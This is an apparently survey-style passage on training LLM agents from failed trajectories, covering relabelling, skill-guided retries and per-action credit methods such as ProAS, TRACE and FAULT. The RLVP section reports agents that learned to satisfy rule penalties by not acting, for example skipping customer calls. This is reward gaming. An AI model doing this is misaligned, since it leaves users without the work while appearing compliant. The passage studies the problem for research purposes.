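The sound steps get a weight of +1 even though they didn't help the model in the previous test. Training on them makes the model more likely to reach the situation where the correction applies. On a sample of 235 problems, the model trained with these steps included solved 202 at least once, compared with 162 when training covered only the correction.

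Also including the successful ending reduced this to 111. Yang and colleagues expected that copying endings would narrow the range of solutions a model explores. The drop may not carry over to agents, because VH-GPO, the method in which a teacher hands control back to the student, did better when the student also imitated its own endings.

The corrected model then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose from 11.7% before any training to 25.6%, but reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5%. Averaged over four maths tests, the scores were:

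| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.0 |
| Imitating the reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 21.2 |
| Corrections, then reinforcement learning | 34.9 |

Corrections made better training data than the reference solutions they came from. A typical correction is under 200 tokens, in a solution that averages nearly 7,000, so the model wrote almost all of the training text itself. Whole reference solutions are written in a style unfamiliar to the model, and Yang and colleagues found that imitating them made its later attempts more random.

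Testing a correction in an agent task also requires restarting from the state before the error, whereas a maths solution has no environment to restore.

### Giving the trajectory a new goal

Relabelling keeps the actions and changes the instruction to one that the agent did fulfil. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning method from 2017. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, adapts it to instructions in ordinary language with a pipeline of four stages:

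1. A failure detector classifies what went wrong and how badly. It discards trajectories with no usable results and those with serious flaws, such as invented observations.
2. An outcome extractor lists what the agent achieved, using only facts that appear in the environment's replies.
3. One language model writes a new instruction that fits those facts, and a different model checks it. The writer gets up to three tries.
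4. A program converts each accepted pair of instruction and trajectory into training data.

Changing the instruction to ask for a blue one-litre ceramic teapot for under 60 dollars could turn the failed teapot attempt into a success. The final purchase would be correct under the new instruction, but the steps that led to it might not be. All five actions would still get a positive weight, including the click on the small teapot, which is a mistake under either instruction. The agent's reason for leaving the first page, that every teapot cost more than 40 dollars, would also no longer make sense.

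Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful trajectories from GPT-3.5 on WebArena, where agents use websites such as a shop and a forum. The pipeline accepted 2,144 of the failures. It cost $2.98 to run and took 26 minutes, with no new attempts in the environment. A similar collection came from ToolBench. These are success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that were not in the training data:

| Training | WebArena | ToolBench |
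|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 44.6 |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9 | 54.8 |
| Same, labelled as failures | 14.5 | 55.6 |
| Successes only | 17.8 | 61.2 |
| ETO | 21.0 | 64.8 |
| AgentHER | 26.5 | 72.6 |

Across four models, AgentHER beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points on WebArena and by 7.6 to 11.4 on ToolBench. Training on failed trajectories labelled as failures was less than a point better than imitating them without labels, which is consistent with the weak results of negative-aware training in WebShop.

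Relabelling worked best for attempts that were incomplete or broke a condition such as a price limit. Success rates for these failures rose by about 10 points on WebArena, compared with 2 points for failures caused by broken tools, which leave little to relabel.

AgentHER still uses some penalties. After imitation, a DPO stage trains the agent to prefer the trajectory under its new instruction to the same trajectory under the original one. This lowers the probability of every action in the failed attempt, including the good search, when the agent gets the original instruction. The standard derivation of DPO doesn't cover such pairs, because the partition function cancels only when both sides share an instruction. Even so, the stage added 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B on WebArena.

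### What false relabels cost

A false relabel teaches the agent that an attempt fulfilled an instruction when it didn't. No program checks the new instructions against the environment, so AgentHER relies on its two language models to catch these cases. Ding removed some of the safeguards and had people judge samples of the accepted pairs:

| Version | Success on WebArena | False relabels |
|---|---|---|
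| Full method | 26.5 | 2.9% |
| One model instead of two | 25.7 | 5.9% |
| No failure detector | 23.8 | 7.5% |
| No confidence threshold | 22.3 | 15.0% |
| Random instructions | 20.4 | – |
| Successes only | 17.8 | – |

Accuracy fell as false relabels became more common, but AgentHER still beat training on successes alone when 15% of relabels were false. The result for random instructions is more surprising, because it suggests that about 30% of AgentHER's gain didn't depend on finding the right goal and may have come from extra practice at operating websites.

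The measured error rates are rough. The 2.9% comes from 4 false relabels among 137 accepted pairs, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. The filter also discards some valid data, since people judged 12 of 31 rejected pairs to be valid.

Even a perfect relabel doesn't show the agent how to do what it originally failed to do. The teapot agent would learn when a 55-dollar teapot is acceptable, but not how to find the one for 32 dollars.

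### Trying again with general advice

*FailForge* goes back to the original task and uses the failures as material for advice. Its training tasks are real software issues:

1. The teacher, Kimi-K2.6, attempts each of 2,401 tasks five times. It solves 1,569 of them at least once, which leaves 832 unsolved.
2. For each unsolved task, the teacher reads its failed attempts, the test results and the reference fix. It then writes a "skill", which is a short guide covering when the advice applies, the principles behind it, common pitfalls and a recommended procedure.
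3. Another model, GPT-5.4, checks whether a reader could reconstruct the fix from the skill. If so, the teacher has to rewrite it.
4. The teacher attempts the task five more times with the skill in view, and the first success enters the training set.
5. The trainer deletes the skill from that trajectory and fine-tunes a smaller model on it, together with the original successes.

A skill might be an instruction to check every place that uses a renamed variable, not just the place where the error appeared. Deleting the skill before training forces the student to learn the procedure instead of relying on the instruction. The score was 1.6 points lower when the skill stayed in the training data.

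The comparison methods made their extra attempts either without help or with a hint specific to the task. The last two columns give the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved on the first attempt:

| Extra training data | Tasks recovered, of 832 | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.6 | 63.6 |
| Five more attempts | 119 | 63.0 | 66.4 |
| Five attempts with a specific hint | 352 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
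| Five attempts with a general skill | 218 | 66.2 | 67.2 |

Specific hints recovered the most tasks but produced a weaker student than general skills did. A teacher with a specific hint can go straight to the fault. Once the trainer deletes the hint, the student trains on a trajectory in which the agent opens the right file for no apparent reason, which is probably hard to learn from. When *FailForge* gave the teacher advice written for a different task in the same repository, skills kept 59% of their recoveries and hints kept only 21%.

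The recovered trajectories were also better training data than the ordinary successes. Replacing some of the original trajectories with an equal number of recovered ones raised the smaller model's score from 59.6% to 63.8%.

The advantage over simply trying again is less certain. It was 0.8 points for the larger model, or 4 issues out of 500. On a test with several programming languages, the two methods tied on the first attempt for both models.

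The method also depends partly on seeing the reference fix. Without it, the smaller model scored 64.2%, only 1.2 points above extra attempts. Most public software tasks come with a reference fix because they are based on issues developers have already solved, but shopping tasks often have no such record. Some skills may also reveal more than they should, since the checking model caught about 78% of the leaks people had identified.

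### When no single step is wrong

*FailForge* replaces failed attempts instead of editing them because it objects to methods that judge individual steps. In a long software task, an agent may skip a relevant piece of code early on and later make its edits in the wrong order because it lacks that context. The patch fails, although no single step is clearly incorrect. *FailForge* argues that methods such as masking and EEF then find little to reuse and amount to ordinary RFT.

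Good evidence supports the premise. Rahman and colleagues found no decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs, and Shen and colleagues found that most of their failed software runs got worse gradually. The skills also support it. Nearly three-quarters of them concern four general habits, such as treating the tests as a specification or carrying a change through to every affected part of the code. Failing at these often means leaving out a step, so there is nothing to mask.

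The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because RFT discards a failed trajectory, whereas masking leaves every step in the loss when the critic finds nothing wrong. The student then learns to imitate the entire failed attempt. Slinko and colleagues found that training on failed attempts without a mask made their agent worse, so a failure caused by omissions could do more harm under masking than the objection suggests.

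This problem affects EEF less because its restarts don't depend on finding a wrong step. An attempt that skipped some code may still have reached a useful state before the omission mattered.

The objection also has not been tested directly. *FailForge* compares its results with those from extra attempts and hints, but not with those from masking or restarts. Slinko and colleagues improved results on the same benchmark by masking, even though their critic missed most of the mistakes, so judgements about single steps have some value in software tasks.

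*FailForge* also relies on a diagnosis, but a wrong one does less harm than it would in masking. If the advice is wrong, the teacher wastes five attempts, but the tests keep the failures out of the training set. A wrong mask directly affects training. However, a task adds nothing to *FailForge*'s training set until the teacher solves it. After the guided attempts, 614 of the 832 tasks were still unsolved, each with ten failed trajectories that a trainer could still mask or relabel.

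## Giving each action of a failed rollout its own credit

Repair methods edit or replace a failed trajectory before training on it, whereas reinforcement learning can leave the trajectory unchanged and adjust the weight on each action. Several recent methods do this, mostly by modifying GRPO, which gives every action in a failed rollout the same penalty. They usually beat GRPO, but they often still penalize sound actions in failed rollouts, by a smaller or larger amount than GRPO does. In one study's ALFWorld tests, most of the gain came from being more selective about successful rollouts.

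### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), a method from 2025, uses only the rollouts that GRPO already collects. Agents attempting the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. GiGPO gathers the actions they took from that state and compares how their rollouts ended. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, build on this comparison, in which the credit for action $t$ is essentially

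$$A^{\text{step}}_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} R - \text{the average of } \gamma^{\,T-t} R \text{ over actions from the same state}$$

Here $R$ is the rollout's final reward and $T$ is its number of actions. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so an early success gets more credit. GiGPO adds this credit to the advantage of the whole rollout.

Suppose five rollouts reach the second page of teapots. Two buy the right teapot and succeed, and three click on the small one and later fail. The average return is about 0.4, so buying gets +0.6 and the misclick gets −0.4. But if all three failing agents go back to the search after the misclick, their returns are all zero, so comparing them gives no credit for going back, and the penalty on the whole rollout remains.

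Zhu and colleagues tested how well this credit identifies mistakes. They had a language model mark the decisive error in each failed rollout, then ranked the rollout's actions from most to least penalized. A method scored 1 if the marked action ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. GiGPO averaged 0.303, barely above the 0.266 of a random ranking. Yet a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO had a 73.9% success rate in ALFWorld, compared with 49.3% under GRPO. This fits the argument that blame can average out, because credit that is nearly uninformative about a single rollout can still be useful over thousands.

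### A graph of known solutions

Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProAS*, compare each action with known ways of completing the task:

1. A graph records the states along successful paths and the actions that connect them, leaving out errors and loops. In ALFWorld it starts from the benchmark's own solutions. In WebShop it starts from annotated subgoals, such as opening the right product and selecting its options.
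2. An action is "reasonable" if the graph contains it. It is "progress-advancing" if it also leads to a state the agent hasn't yet visited in that rollout. Clicking on a size that is already selected can be reasonable, but it doesn't advance.
3. In rollouts with a positive advantage, unreasonable actions get zero weight.
4. In rollouts with a negative advantage, each action's penalty depends on how many non-advancing actions remain, counting the action itself.
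5. When a rollout succeeds in a new way, the trainer adds its valid steps to the graph.

Write $\text{Rea}_t$ and $\text{PA}_t$ for the two labels, each 1 or 0. The count of non-advancing actions, which Ding and colleagues call Future-Drift, is

$$D_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (1 - \text{PA}_k)$$

If $A$ is the rollout's advantage under GRPO and $\bar D$ is the average of $D_t$ over its actions, the new advantage is

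$$\tilde A_t = \begin{cases} \text{Rea}_t \cdot A & \text{if } A > 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{D_t}{\bar D} \cdot A & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the graph for the teapot task contains one solution, which is to search, move to the next page and buy the right teapot. The failed attempt then gets these penalties, as multiples of GRPO's:

| Action | Reasonable | Advancing | $D_t$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
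| 1. Good search | Yes | Yes | 3 | 1.25 |
| 2. Next page | Yes | Yes | 3 | 1.25 |
| 3. Click on the small teapot | No | No | 3 | 1.25 |
| 4. Back to the search | No | No | 2 | 0.83 |
| 5. Purchase over the price limit | No | No | 1 | 0.42 |

The two good opening actions get a larger penalty than under GRPO, and the purchase that ruined the attempt gets the smallest penalty. ProAS therefore shifts blame among the actions of a failed rollout but never rewards a good one. An action goes unpenalized only if it and every later action make progress.

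The same thing happens in one of Ding and colleagues' examples. An agent spends 50 steps failing to examine a bowl under a desk lamp, and its only useful action is walking to the desk at step 8. By the formula, that action gets 1.66 times the uniform penalty, while a malformed command at step 50 gets 0.04 times that penalty.

### Whether earlier errors deserve more blame

Early actions are penalised more because a mistake can lead to further mistakes. Ding and colleagues tested this in two ALFWorld tasks. In one, the agent stood at a desk with the keychain it had to put there. It succeeded in 41 of 50 continuations (82%). When they added four useless actions to the history in the agent's prompt, without changing the room, it succeeded in 29 of 50 (58%). The drop is probably too large to be chance, but it comes from one situation and one small model.

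For the other test, they returned to four points in the failed bowl rollout, forbade the action the agent had originally taken there, and let it continue 50 times:

| Forbidden action | Later non-advancing actions, including this one | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 47 | 24% |
| Step 28 | 23 | 16% |
| Step 40 | 11 | 10% |
| Step 47 | 4 | 0% |

Forbidding earlier errors rescued more continuations than forbidding later ones. But the agent also had more steps left after an earlier restart, which could produce the same pattern even if the forbidden action didn't matter. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a general causal estimate. A control that restarted from the same points without forbidding anything would have helped separate the two explanations.

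They also report that non-advancing actions are "heavily concentrated" in the rollouts that fail under GRPO, at 93.1% for ALFWorld and 76.1% for WebShop. This could mean that 93.1% of all non-advancing actions in ALFWorld occur in failed rollouts, or that 93.1% of the actions in failed rollouts don't advance. The wording favours the first reading, but the paper's matching figure for successful rollouts supports the second, because it is the share of actions in those rollouts that are unreasonable (41.6% in ALFWorld). Non-advancing actions aren't necessarily wrong, since an agent that looks around a room to find a bowl may be acting sensibly without moving along the graph.

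### What ProAS achieved, and which part did the work

Ding and colleagues added ProAS to GRPO, to GiGPO and to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These are success rates for Qwen2.5 models, averaged over three training runs:

| Base method and model size | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with ProAS | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with ProAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5B | 70.3 | 87.0 | 57.0 | 64.6 |
| DAPO, 1.5B | 82.3 | 86.5 | 57.3 | 66.7 |
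| GiGPO, 1.5B | 90.1 | 91.9 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| GRPO, 7B | 80.7 | 89.1 | 67.7 | 70.8 |
| DAPO, 7B | 88.8 | 89.6 | 68.8 | 70.6 |
| GiGPO, 7B | 93.8 | 94.3 | 70.3 | 70.1 |

ProAS helped most where the base method was weakest. Its gains over GiGPO are small for a test of 128 tasks, especially since each run's score comes from the checkpoint that did best on those same tasks. ProAS also reached fixed success targets in 1.1 to 2.4 times fewer updates.

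The next table varies the treatment of successful and failed rollouts separately, using GRPO and the 1.5B model:

| Successful rollouts | Failed rollouts | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward every action | Same penalty for every action | 70.3 | 57.0 |
| Reward every action | Penalty by later non-advancing actions | 71.6 | 63.8 |
| Mask unreasonable actions | Same penalty for every action | 83.3 | 64.6 |
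| Mask unreasonable actions | Penalty by later non-advancing actions | 87.0 | 64.6 |
| Mask unreasonable actions | Penalty by number of steps left | 81.5 | 63.0 |
| Mask unreasonable actions | No penalty on reasonable actions | 72.9 | 63.8 |

In ALFWorld, masking bad actions in successful rollouts gave 13 of the 16.7 points gained. Redistributing the penalties in failed rollouts added only 1.3 points without masking and 3.7 with it. In WebShop, either change alone produced nearly all of the gain.

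In the last row, exempting reasonable actions from the penalty lowered ALFWorld success by 10 points compared with penalising every action equally, so sparing good actions does not always help. One likely reason is that GRPO's rewards and penalties cancel for an action that is equally common in successes and failures, and without the penalties, training keeps raising that action's probability. "Reasonable" actions also include valid ones that go in circles, so the exemption protects some unproductive behaviour.

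The method can work with an incomplete graph, but not with random labels. When Ding and colleagues deleted 40% of the graph, ALFWorld success was 77.3%, still above GRPO, largely because new successes filled some of the gaps. Without those additions, it was 72.1%. Random labels lowered it to 47.7%, far below GRPO. A graph built from a 7B model's successful rollouts reached 83.6%, nearly as high as one built from the official solutions.

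A new solution gets less credit when its path is missing from the graph. In one rollout, the agent had to look at a pencil under a lamp, and the graph contained only a solution with pencil 2. The agent succeeded with pencil 1, but its final action got zero weight because it counted as unreasonable under the old graph. The trainer then added the action to the graph for later rollouts.

### Credit from the correct answer

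For questions that require many web searches, the trainer has the correct answer but rarely a known path to it. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the answer to measure progress. After each tool call, the trainer computes the probability that a frozen copy of the model, taken before training, assigns to the correct answer given the transcript so far.

Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after $k$ tool calls. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$, and the tool call that follows gets the credit

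$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap gets a credit of 0.69, one that adds nothing gets zero, and one that makes the answer less likely gets a negative credit. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so an agent can't raise its total by repeating searches that add no information.

One failed rollout shows why a single penalty for every action is too coarse. The agent had to compare two fear-themed activities from different web pages and say which came later in the alphabet. The correct answer was "Leap of Faith", and the transcript contained the evidence for it after three calls. The agent then searched a page for "loft drop trust exercise". The phrase matched an echo of the agent's earlier query, but the agent took it for the title of an activity and gave it as the answer. That search call got a credit of −4.83.

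TRACE doesn't use these credits directly. A search may only return links, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens one, so each call gets a weighted average of its own credit and those of the next two calls. Calls near the end also get a share of the final outcome. TRACE then adds a fifth of the result to GRPO's advantage. With the settings that Tao and colleagues list, the weights for this rollout work out as follows:

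| Tool call | One-step credit | Weight if 2 of 8 rollouts succeed | Weight if all 8 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.47 | −0.37 | +0.21 |
| 2 | +0.13 | −0.47 | +0.11 |
| 3 | +1.49 | −0.83 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −1.15 | −0.43 |
| 5. Search for the wrong phrase | −4.83 | −1.73 | −0.97 |

GRPO would give every call in the failed rollout −0.58 if two of the eight rollouts succeeded, and zero if all eight failed. TRACE puts the largest penalty on the mistake in both cases. When other rollouts succeed, it still penalizes the useful first call, but less. When every rollout fails, it gives the first call a positive weight, so the agent can learn from a task it never solves. The third call was just as useful, but it gets a penalty in both cases because its average includes the mistake two calls later.

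Compared with GRPO, TRACE raised the average score over four search benchmarks from 29.5 to 34.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 32.5 to 38.1 for a 30-billion-parameter one. It scored higher on all eight combinations of model and benchmark, which makes luck unlikely even though the ablations came from single training runs. The benefit disappeared when the lookahead was too long. On BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, the smaller model scored 35.6 with the best lookahead length and 28.9 with the longest, slightly below GRPO's 30.0.

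Per-action credit can also penalize the wrong decision. In another failed rollout, the agent had to count how many of three women had the surname Bush. It searched an incomplete page for the name, found nothing and concluded that none of them did. TRACE gave the search −4.05 because the frozen model assigned the correct answer a lower probability after the empty result. But searching the page was reasonable, and the agent's mistake was concluding too much from the result.

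Tao and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with short, known answers. A software fix can look very different from the reference fix and still pass all the tests, so the probability of the reference text may be a poor measure of progress on coding tasks.

### An agent that diagnoses its own errors

Zhu and colleagues use neither a graph nor the probability of an answer. In their method, FAULT, the agent reads its own finished rollout, with the outcome, and lists its errors:

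1. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol diagnoses a set of rollouts, and the agent learns to write similar diagnoses.
2. During training, the agent names the type of each error, the step where it occurred and an exact quote from that step. A program discards errors whose quotes don't match.
3. The trainer estimates a price for each type of error by comparing successful and failed rollouts on the same task. A type that doesn't go with failure costs nothing.
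4. Each rollout gets a limited total penalty, which the trainer divides among the flagged steps according to those prices.

If step $t$ gets the penalty $\delta_t$ and the rollout's final reward is $R$, its credit relative to the other steps on that task is

$$A_t = (R - \delta_t) - \text{the average of } (R - \delta) \text{ over all steps}$$

If every rollout fails, $R$ is zero and each step's credit is the average penalty minus its own, so unflagged actions get a small positive weight. If some rollouts succeed, the average is much higher, so most of the sound actions in failed rollouts are still penalised, as under TRACE. FAULT also compares steps taken from similar states, as GiGPO does.

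FAULT got a usable signal from 95% of ALFWorld groups, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO. It was also much better than GiGPO at finding the marked error, scoring 0.494 on the test that ranked actions by penalty. When all three methods started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, already trained to write diagnoses, FAULT reached 91.0% in ALFWorld, GiGPO 80.6% and GRPO 71.6%. But on shorter question-answering tasks with a search engine, FAULT scored 43.8, below GiGPO (46.5) and GRPO (45.7).

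Matching quotes shows that the agent did what the diagnosis describes, but not that the action was a mistake. The penalties provide some protection, because a label that appears equally often in successes and failures should carry a small penalty. But a sound action is still penalized if the agent wrongly gives it a label with a large penalty. The diagnoses get no reinforcement learning update, so training doesn't directly encourage the agent to report fewer errors.

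### The case for leaving failures alone

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives individual searches their own credit only when the agent succeeds. Its method, CW-GRPO, uses a 120-billion-parameter model to judge whether each search found new and relevant evidence and whether the reasoning behind it was sound. In a successful rollout, only searches that pass both tests share the reward. If two of four searches pass, those two get twice the usual advantage and the others get zero. In a failed rollout, every search keeps the same penalty.

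The reason is that failed searches are hard to judge:

- A repeated query may look redundant when the agent is checking ambiguous evidence.
- A poor later search may follow from an earlier misreading, so it isn't the main cause of the failure.
- A search can find nothing because the collection lacks the document or the search engine misses it, even though the query was sensible.
- An agent that answers too soon makes its mistake in the answer, after all the searches.

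Wang and colleagues could reliably detect one failure pattern, which was confusing two entities with similar names. Their objections also apply to the "Bush" search, where TRACE blamed a sensible check for an unhelpful reply.

CW-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 29.88 to 31.38, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 21.00 to 22.31, on 400 hard questions with four answers each. These gains are small for a test of this size. Giving all the reward to the searches that contributed worked better than spreading it more evenly.

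Using either test alone made the 8B model worse than ordinary GRPO, with scores of 29.19 and 28.56. So selective credit hurt when the criterion was incomplete, even in successful rollouts. The judge agreed with a human annotator on about 96% of 97 searches, but these all came from successful rollouts, so its accuracy on failed ones is unknown. Using the judge also raised total GPU time by about two-thirds, from four GPUs for 8.8 hours to five for 11.7 hours.

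Wang and colleagues argue for the uniform penalty without comparing it to a version that reweights failures. They admit that the uniform penalty leaves failures underused. The ProAS results give their choice some support, since masking actions in successes while keeping the penalties uniform produced most of the ALFWorld gain. But the full version of ProAS did better, so a uniform penalty isn't necessarily best.

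### Penalties that an agent can avoid by doing nothing

Some actions are bad whether or not the task succeeds. For example, a phone agent shouldn't call a customer outside business hours, even if the call would resolve the problem. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) point out that software can often detect such actions reliably, while progress is much harder to verify. Their method uses a program to check each action against fixed rules. It penalizes only the action that breaks a rule, and credits an action that does what a rule requires. It also keeps the ordinary outcome reward.

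In the teapot example, a rule against exceeding the price limit would add a penalty to the final purchase but not to the search. The outcome reward would still count against all five actions.

Li and Shi's main rule is to penalise specific actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps at all. The danger is greatest on hard tasks, where all the rollouts in a group may fail. The outcome then gives no signal, so the penalty alone determines the update, which favours whichever rollout did least.

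Even a precise penalty can cause this problem if nothing rewards the agent for trying. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems and penalised only the proof steps that produced an error. Its success rate fell to nearly zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress rescued one of three runs. In simulated airline customer service, rules such as confirming before a call had little to do with the reward, and the agent learned to satisfy them by not making the calls.

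With an outcome reward and suitable rules, penalties worked much better. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model's harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. It took about 13 productive actions instead of 4, so it hadn't become passive. But it solved 9.7% of tasks, compared with 12.2% under the outcome reward alone, a difference within the variation between runs. In a software-repair test, a similar reward made an 8-billion-parameter model run tests and edit code far more often, yet it solved essentially none of the bugs.

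These experiments are better evidence for the warning about inaction than for any exact figure. Li works for Pine AI, which makes phone agents. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction.

ProAS does not break the rule, even though its penalties depend on non-advancing actions, because it only redistributes a failed rollout's penalty and keeps the average per action the same. An agent that does nothing and fails is not penalized less for having wasted fewer steps.

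### Where each method gets its credit, and what errors do

| Method | Source of credit | Main cost or requirement | If the credit is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Outcomes of other actions from the same state | States must recur, but no extra model is needed | Luck later in a rollout changes the credit, though more rollouts reduce the noise |
| ProAS | Graph of successful paths | Known solutions for each task | A valid new action loses its reward, or adds to the penalties before it |
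| TRACE | Probability of the correct answer | A frozen model and a short known answer | A sensible search gets blamed for a misleading result |
| FAULT | The agent's own diagnoses, priced by outcomes | Initial training from a stronger model and three diagnoses per rollout | A sound action gets a penalty, within a fixed limit |
| CW-GRPO | A language model's judgement of each search | About two-thirds more GPU time | The wrong searches get the reward in a success, while failures are unaffected |
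| RLVP | Fixed rules about actions | Someone has to write suitable rules | The agent may stop acting |

The method that needs the fewest resources can be enough when states recur. In Ding and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, GiGPO alone beat GRPO with ProAS by 3 to 5 points at both model sizes, without using any known solutions. The two scored about the same in WebShop. But searches on the open web rarely lead two agents to the same state. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, their version of GiGPO averaged about 3 points below ordinary GRPO with both models.

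Small errors may matter more when a language model assigns the credit. Li and Shi compared penalties based on a fixed rule with penalties based on the model's own judgement. The model flagged every violation, and 94% of its flags were correct. But agents trained on its judgement committed 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 under the rule, and never completed the task. Li and Shi attribute this to the 6% of flags that were false. Task success under the rule averaged only 33%, apparently because one run in three succeeded, so the violation counts are stronger evidence.

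FAULT also relies on the model's own judgement, but it improved results in ALFWorld. Several differences could explain this, including its checks on quotes, its use of outcomes to set penalty sizes and its limit on the total penalty. That limit keeps every step of a successful rollout above every step of a failed one in the comparison across the task, even if the model wrongly blames a step.
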